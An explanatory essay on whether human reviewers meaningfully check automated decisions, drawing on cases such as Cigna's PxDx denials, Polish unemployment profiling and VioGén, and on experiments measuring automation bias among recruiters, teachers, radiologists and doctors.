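Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. The second Cigna doctor had at least considered the records and still reached the wrong decision, so a longer review does not guarantee a better one. Cigna estimated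 in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so most would never get this second review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In a statement read in an interview carried by OPB, a public broadcaster, the company added that automation pays providers quickly and gives medical directors time for more complex reviews. That may be true of the claims the system approves, but the company did not explain what a doctor can check in 1.2 seconds.

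Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), but dismissed the claims for denied benefits while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. A patient who receives a denial letter with a doctor's signature may be unable to tell which process produced it.

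By late August 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to file their arguments on that question between October 2026 and March 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The denials in ProPublica's records predate SB 1120, so the two cases may not settle what that law requires of a reviewer.

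The same problem occurs in recruitment, in a less extreme form. In 2026, the ICO published its findings on about 30 UK employers' use of automated recruitment tools. A typical tool scores each candidate's suitability from written applications or skills tests, and a hiring manager decides who goes through. Most employers told the ICO that this was decision support, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

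In the ICO's case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as rubber-stamped. Its evidence is what the manager read, which is more useful than how often the manager overrode a score, because even a very careful manager with 300 applicants and five interview slots has to reject nearly everybody.

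A manager who reads only the best-scoring applications can also correct only one kind of error. The manager may notice from the answers or at the interview that the tool has overrated a candidate, but nobody reads the answers that would show it has underrated one. Reading all 300 applications at five minutes each would take 25 hours, though, and employers buy these tools largely to avoid that work.

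Organisations describe their own checking more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covers many uses of AI besides recruitment, so it doesn't directly contradict the ICO's findings, but the employers in the ICO's study would probably have said that they check outputs too. The ICO also mentions a background-checking company's survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

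### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system took eight facts from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor entered the answers to 16 more questions during an interview. The system then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change. About a third of people were placed in the third profile and lost access to most training and employment programmes.

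Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, so that is one or two changes per caseload. 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. A later estimate put the share of changed profiles below 4%, so 0.58% may be too low for the whole period, but overrides were rare by either figure.

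The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. These times cover the entire conversation, so counsellors had little time to consider whether the result made sense.

Lack of time was only one obstacle to changing a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain that the counsellor also had to type a justification, and that the software displayed a green warning that it registered every change. Counsellors could accept a profile without typing a justification or seeing the warning. The EDPS adds that counsellors had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Staff also worried about repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a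 decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

A counsellor in that position may know that a profile is wrong and still not change it. This is not automation bias, because the counsellor doesn't believe the output. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override its results. *How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the Polish system, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on people's cognitive limits. It also identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences. Training counsellors to be more sceptical would have achieved little in an office whose manager had forbidden overrides.

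The override rate also misses what counsellors did before the system produced a profile. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers to choose from, and none was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she would choose "too much competition" for a homeless person if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. A counsellor who picks answers to get a particular profile and then accepts it has used plenty of judgement, but the software records only that she agreed.

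The Polish figures show very high agreement between counsellors and the system, and the short interviews suggest that much of it was superficial. We can't tell from the figures how many wrong profiles counsellors approved, partly because there was no clear standard for a right one. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work.

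The ministry had promoted the system as an objective alternative to its staff's subjective assessments, so it may have seen the low number of overrides as a success. But in an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of local offices said profiling was useless in their daily work. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not specified in law what data it could use, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

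The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has a similar imbalance. It recommends which cases immigration enforcement staff should act on, using information such as a person's immigration history and criminal record. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, but they have to write an explanation if they reject it. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and helps staff to prioritise their work, and that a person reviews every recommendation.

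Those documents did not show how often officials reject a recommendation or how long they spend on one, so they are not evidence of rubber-stamping or high agreement. They show only that the design makes agreeing easier. Asking officials to explain an override makes sense, since they can also be wrong or biased. But if they also had to give a short reason for accepting a recommendation, agreeing would no longer save them time, and an auditor could see what they had considered.

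Performance targets can have the same effect as a tedious form. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices. The EDPS reports that investigations found many employees processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. This is evidence of rubber-stamping, although it does not include a time per case or an override rate. Cigna likewise sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

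### What does 95% agreement mean?

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the woman a set of questions and enters her answers, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button and closer monitoring. Officers receive training in when to overrule the score.

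A 2014 study of VioGén, the algorithm Spanish police use to forecast gender violence, found that officers kept its automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Spanish officials gave the same figure to The New York Times in 2024, in a report republished by Malaysia's The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

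The figure doesn't establish that conclusion, because officers who considered every case carefully might also keep 95% of the scores if the scores were usually right. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the officer has just interviewed the woman and so has at least some evidence to compare with the score.

Of the women whom VioGén rated at low risk, 14% reported being harmed again, as did 8% of those rated at negligible risk, according to Interior Ministry figures in The Star. At the first rate, if 1,000 women received a low score, 140 would later report harm. If officers raised 5% of the scores and chose perfectly, they would better protect 50 of those 140 women and leave the other 90 with a low score. More overrides might therefore have helped. However, some of the 90 may have shown no sign of danger at the interview, and women at low risk are still sometimes attacked, so a later attack doesn't prove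 that the officer missed something.

The same report describes a judicial review of 98 homicides in which VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. This figure can't show how well officers review scores, because the judicial review covered only women who were killed. It left out women with the same scores who came to no further harm, and women whom an officer saved by raising the score.

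A better sign of rubber-stamping would be a drop in overrides when officers are busy. According to a summary of Eticas's audit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, officers raised the risk in 5% of cases and did so less often when they felt overworked. The software does not become more accurate when an officer is overworked, so a drop in overrides would suggest that some women's cases got less attention. But the auditors acknowledge that their sample was not representative. According to a press report in the same database, the Interior Ministry dismissed the audit as lacking academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews when police had carried out more than five million risk assessments. That criticism weakens the finding about overwork more than the 95% figure, which officials have themselves reported.

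The ministry also refused requests for access to VioGén's databases, which could have shown whether the scores that officers changed were the wrong ones. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

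Lawyers who use a chatbot for research are also reviewing an automated output, and they are well qualified to do it. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and references, but anyone with access to a legal database can usually discover this within a minute or two by looking up the case.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. The lawyer who did the research had practised for about 30 years. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a 2025 case before the High Court in London, 18 of the 45 authorities in the claimant's documents did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself using AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without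 checking.

These lawyers could have caught the errors, but they did not check. They knew how to find a case, they had the means to do it, and no manager had forbidden them to object. Invented citations are therefore a purer example of rubber-stamping than most of the others, since a lawyer who assessed the citation at all would have found that the case did not exist.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries worldwide before the end of 2025 and has continued to grow. The database is evidence that a licence, professional duties and the risk of public embarrassment have not been enough to make every lawyer check AI output. The total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers, because many entries concern people who represented themselves, and courts sometimes only issued a warning. It also cannot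 be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how often lawyers looked up a chatbot's citations and removed them, and some invented cases have surely escaped notice.

### Reviewers who noticed wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that reviewers at work can resist a wrong output. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses administrative records to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

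A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had begun to take the scores into account after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

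This is much more informative than an override rate because it separates agreement with correct scores from agreement with wrong ones. Reviewers who rubber-stamped every score would have followed both equally often. The fault also worked much like a seeded-error test, but with real cases in ordinary work. Because the errors were not randomised, the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that affected the decisions.

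The screeners had an advantage over Cigna's doctors and the bank employee with no payslips because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include, and could look up the family's history. If the tool gave a low score to a child whose teacher had described fresh bruises, the screener had a specific reason to doubt the score. The study does not show that the screeners caught most of the wrong scores, or that staff with less information would do as well.

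Later research in the county mostly supports this explanation. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that workers relied on the tool more or less depending on what else they knew about a case and what they believed about the tool's limits. The workers also felt organisational pressure over how they used it, much as the Polish counsellors did. They sometimes disagreed with the score because it predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they were more concerned with whether the child was safe now.

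*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examines four years of a county's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers changed the results substantially, so they were not simply approving every recommendation. It is harder to say whether each change was a correction, because a smaller gap does not show which children needed an investigation, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

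## What do reviewers do in experiments when the system is wrong, and does expertise help?

In experiments, reviewers often accept wrong outputs, and expertise sometimes makes this less common but doesn't eliminate it. In two studies, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, but in one of them they still misjudged more than half of the images on which the advice was wrong. Experiments can show what reviewers do when the system is wrong, which records from job centres and police forces leave unclear, because researchers usually plant the errors and so know which outputs are wrong.

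### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest of these experiments in the summer of 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment tested whether human oversight stops a biased system from producing biased decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

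The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that represented job performance. Each also received a loan of experimental money, which was tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender, which represented repaying a debt. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

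The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how much each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that relying on it would not. Everyone's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

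People were as willing to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning, but they weren't very willing to follow either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still shifted the results. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

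These professionals overrode the recommendations too often to have been rubber-stamping them, so they were failing in another way. Before the choices began, each had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced people with an AI as much as people without one. Some of the professionals therefore overrode a fair recommendation to pick the kind of applicant they preferred. In an override log, a banker who does this looks as conscientious as one who has spotted a mistake.

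The overrides also cost most of the recruiters money. They would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they followed it so loosely that those with an AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the explanation may be simpler. A recruiter might ignore a recommendation because she prefers a compatriot, whether or not she has any view about algorithms.

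Participants reviewing the generic AI's grades had only the few facts that the model had used, with no payslips to check and no applicant to phone. However, the screen showed how much gender and nationality had added to each grade, so a reviewer who wanted to avoid discrimination could have disregarded those two lines. Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest why people might not do so. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

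### Large errors and good systems

People may also correct the wrong outputs. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. They could get help from a statistical model or from another person, which gave almost identical estimates. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions.

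The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. A safeguard should correct large errors more often and by more. One likely reason for the result is that a short profile gave the students no independent way to tell that an estimate was far off, so an error of 40 places out of 100 looked much like an error of five. The students had no professional training in the task, and Sele and Chugunova expect the results to depend on the reviewer's expertise and what the reviewer can see. Still, the right to adjust made people more willing to use the system while making its results less accurate, which should worry an organisation that adds a reviewer mainly to reassure the public.

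Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* examines whether a better system makes its reviewer worse. The argument is that checking takes effort. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by reading a CV carefully, but this is worthwhile only if the recommendation has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. If the system is right 75% of the time, the recruiter reads every CV and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter reads none of them and gets 15% wrong, so the better system leads to worse decisions.

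With these round numbers, every recommendation is equally doubtful. In Dell'Acqua's model, the doubt varies from one candidate to the next, and a more precise system leaves fewer candidates doubtful enough to be worth checking. For simplicity, Dell'Acqua also assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort is always right. But the employee in the loan example could make every effort and still miss the parental leave, because his screen doesn't show it.

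To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, on mathematical ability alone. The profiles came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with AI knew which system they had and practised with it before making the judgments that counted.

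Recruiters did better with any of the three systems than with none, and best with the perfect one. But those with the 75% system judged candidates better than those with the 85% system, spent longer on each application and followed the recommendations less often. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, and was weaker for the simple decision whether to interview. The evidence that recruiters made less effort with the 85% system is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made fewer correct decisions.

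The result means that a bank can't assume, after upgrading its scoring system, that its employees will still catch errors at the rate it measured under the old one. An employee may be just as able to judge each section of the file as before, but have less reason to look.

### What explanations can hide

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explaining a decision helps people check it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published the experiment. The 8,860 participants were UK adults from an online panel. They stood in for consumers receiving a credit decision and had no training in lending.

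Each participant imagined being the applicant in five cases and either accepted or challenged the decision. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals. In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm had used a debt collection account that did not exist, according to the applicant's profile. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and left out everything in the applicant's favour, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

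One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw which items the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or harmed the application. A third saw both kinds of information for the items used, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table shows roughly what share of each group challenged each wrong refusal.

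| Explanation | Debt account that did not exist | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Items used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Both | 94% | 71% | 36% |
| Both, with the decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% |

Knowing which items mattered made people slightly better at noticing a false entry but much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have missed the problem because they had more to read, or because they checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and not whether the rule made sense. The effect of adding the rule fits the second suggestion quite well. People with the fuller explanations were also four to six percentage points more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

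The parental-leave refusal resembles the last two errors more than the first. If the bank's screen displayed the rule "refuse if average income over twelve months is below £1,800", the employee could check the sum, find it correct and confirm. A trained lender might well be quicker than a consumer to ask whether a twelve-month average is the right figure, but we can't learn that from this experiment. Some of its judgments about which refusals were wrong are also debatable. Anyone could verify that the debt account did not exist, but the other two refusals were counted as wrong because they differed from the researchers' own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment.

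### Teachers who knew how to mark

Most participants in these experiments had no special ability to judge the outputs they reviewed. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) instead gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task that any of them could do.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, beside a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too generous. A random half of the teachers believed a colleague had proposed the 5, and the rest believed an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own grade.

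When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too generous, final grades were nearly two points from the fair grade under either label, with no significant difference.

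The 22% is easy to misread because most of the shortfall occurred even without AI, when teachers failed to fully correct a colleague's grade. The label made this moderately worse, and only for harsh grades. The task only required counting correct answers, so a lack of subject knowledge can hardly explain the label's effect.

Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. In a questionnaire, teachers rated the AI's ability below a human grader's in both cases, but the gap was smaller when the AI had been harsh. They answered after grading, so some may have been justifying the grades they had just given. If the explanation is right and carries over to lending, reviewers would be more inclined to trust a refusal because it is the harsh output, which would put the woman in the loan example at a disadvantage.

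The AI label most affected teachers who taught humanities, described themselves as good with technology, were under 51, or had a master's degree or doctorate. In each of these groups, it widened the gap on harsh grades by 0.44 to 0.53 points. The effect was small and could have been zero among teachers who taught science, were older, had only a bachelor's degree, or were less sure of their technical skills. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

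*AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article published by one researcher's university, presents this as a finding that the most capable users are the most likely to defer. The paper is more cautious and notes that the estimates for some groups overlap, so the differences between them may be partly chance. It is clearer that a higher degree gave these teachers no visible protection.

### Radiologists and years of practice

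Radiology has better evidence on experience, because several studies have compared beginners with veterans on the same images. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

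When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The inexperienced were also more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that a mammogram was more suspicious than it was.

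Experience mattered, but it took a great deal to make much difference. It is less certain how much of the failure was due to the suggestions. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study did not test the radiologists without the system, so some of those 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) filled that gap with a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a weakened artery. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. In half the scans, the software had flagged something harmless.

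These false alarms badly misled the three beginners. Without the software, they rated the harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for three moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for three very experienced ones. The research offers no clearer case of expertise protecting a reviewer, but this one rests on three people at each level. The very experienced radiologists also specialized in brain imaging, so the effect of their years of practice can't be separated from that of their specialist knowledge.

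The same software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that withheld the tool from junior staff to prevent automation bias would have avoided some needless follow-up scans but missed nearly a third of the aneurysms.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI help. This seems at first to contradict the evidence above. They compared how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI, for 15 possible findings. On a scale of 0 to 100, error fell by as much as 1.4 points for some radiologists and rose by as much as 1.3 for others. When the researchers combined all three characteristics to predict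 who would gain more, that group improved by 0.07 points and the other by 0.09.

Skill at reading X-rays without AI didn't predict how much a radiologist benefited from it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate cases. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false association in which weaker radiologists seemed to gain most. This happens because a radiologist who does badly on a set of cases through bad luck will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without help. If the same cases are used to measure both, the bad luck is mistaken for weakness and the recovery for a benefit of the AI. A bank could make the same mistake if it gave its worst-performing reviewers a new tool and credited the tool with their improvement.

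The accuracy of the AI's predictions did matter. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on about half of the individual findings.

The contradiction with the other two studies is smaller than it looks, because Yu and colleagues measured how much the AI changed a radiologist's accuracy across all the cases, not how often each radiologist caught a wrong prediction. An experienced radiologist who rejected more predictions, both wrong and right, could benefit as much overall as a beginner who accepted nearly all of them.

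Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed a similar pattern. Those with more experience in human resources did better than the less experienced when they had the 75% system, but worse when they had the 85% system or the perfect one. They were more willing to depart from the advice whichever system they had, which helped only when the advice was poor. Experience had made them more independent, but not sensitive enough to know when they should depart from the advice.

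### Does training in AI help?

A reviewer might know the subject well and still trust an AI system too much because nobody has explained how such systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

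The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional sources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who received altered recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73%. The leading diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the altered recommendations worsened performance only in the other three cases, the drop in those cases was about twice the average drop.

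Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these doctors safe from bad advice, though untrained doctors might have done much worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. The label did affect the Greek teachers, but only when the grade was harsh, and they were also too reluctant to correct a colleague. A reviewer who has trouble disagreeing with a machine may have nearly as much trouble disagreeing with a senior lender.

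Experts can also go wrong because the system fails to flag something. Sánchez reports a study in which ten professional breast-scan readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On scans with a cancer that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had included more errors than such a system would normally make. Still, the lack of a prompt seems to have reassured these professionals that there was nothing to find. Several radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study were similarly relaxed about what their software might miss, because they assumed that its makers had designed it to catch everything.

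### When does skill improve the final decision?

The evidence from court is closer to real work. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and their decisions were also fairer.

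All of these people were judges, so their job title did not distinguish the few whose overrides helped from the many whose overrides did harm. The good ones seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events, though the researchers call their evidence for this suggestive. It agrees with what happened in Allegheny County, where child-welfare screeners who had heard the caller's allegations were less likely to follow a wrong score. It also means that a court would have to measure its reviewers' overrides to find the good ones, because qualifications would not reveal them.

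Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 survey of experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people on their own were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer's skill therefore does help, but its effect depends on how it compares with the system's skill at the same task. In lending, a reviewer may be better than the system at judging some parts of a file and worse at judging others.

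A trial that Sánchez describes shows that a skilled person may add little to a better system, or gain little from it. Fifty American doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently took little of its good advice. Nobody measured why, but they may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed answers that conflicted with their first impression.

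More recent reviews lean slightly towards a benefit from seniority. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds no clear difference between junior and senior doctors using AI before adjusting for the type of scan, but finds that juniors do worse after the adjustment. This result is about overall accuracy, and juniors may have been less accurate to begin with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research more directly relevant to review, in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with incorrect AI outputs.

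### What laboratory tasks leave out

The percentages from the older studies are poor estimates of what a reviewer would do today. The Zurich students took part in 2021 and the Italian and German professionals in 2023, before most people had much experience of working with AI. By the time of the teachers' experiment, nearly half of the participants used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. The systems have also become far more capable, so the relative skill of reviewer and machine, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to be so important, has changed in many tasks.

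Newer work has confirmed the general pattern but has not established its size. In a large 2026 study, Goulas and colleagues found that experts still leave obvious errors partly uncorrected. But Sánchez, who searched the medical literature up to August 2026, had only the 2023 mammography experiment for estimating how wrong suggestions affect readers at different levels of experience, and classes it as a preliminary signal. The "AI" in that experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the chatbot in the doctors' trial was wrong in three of six. Systems in use usually err much less often. The laboratory results could therefore be too pessimistic, because real reviewers see fewer bad suggestions, or too optimistic, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

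Results in ordinary practice can look much better than those in the laboratory. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readers, and did 44% less reading. A good system and skilled staff together produced a large benefit, but the results don't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong. An organisation could therefore have excellent overall results even if its reviewers catch few of the system's errors.

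Experiments also tend to take away the reviewer's best means of catching an error. The Joint Research Centre limited its models to facts that the professionals could also see, which made the comparison simpler but left the professionals with no extra information to use. The teachers, for example, couldn't ask the student what she had meant. In actual lending or teaching, the decisive evidence is often a document or conversation that the system never had. Several Greek teachers made this point when the researchers invited comments, mentioning pupils who had been ill or had learning difficulties. Reviewers may do much better than these experiments suggest if they can get such evidence, but probably not if they have only four minutes and no payslips.

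The experiments also lack the pressures of a job, such as a manager who discourages overrides or a target for the number of files to clear. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding flagged by the AI even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. One said that referring doctors also become uneasy when the software has flagged something, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. The very experienced readers who ignored false alarms in the study might therefore act on some of them in a hospital.

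An experiment that lasts an hour also can't show how years of working with a system affect expertise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics began using AI for this, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Different patients or the time of year might explain some of the fall. If the AI was the cause, the expertise that makes someone a good reviewer had begun to weaken within a few months.

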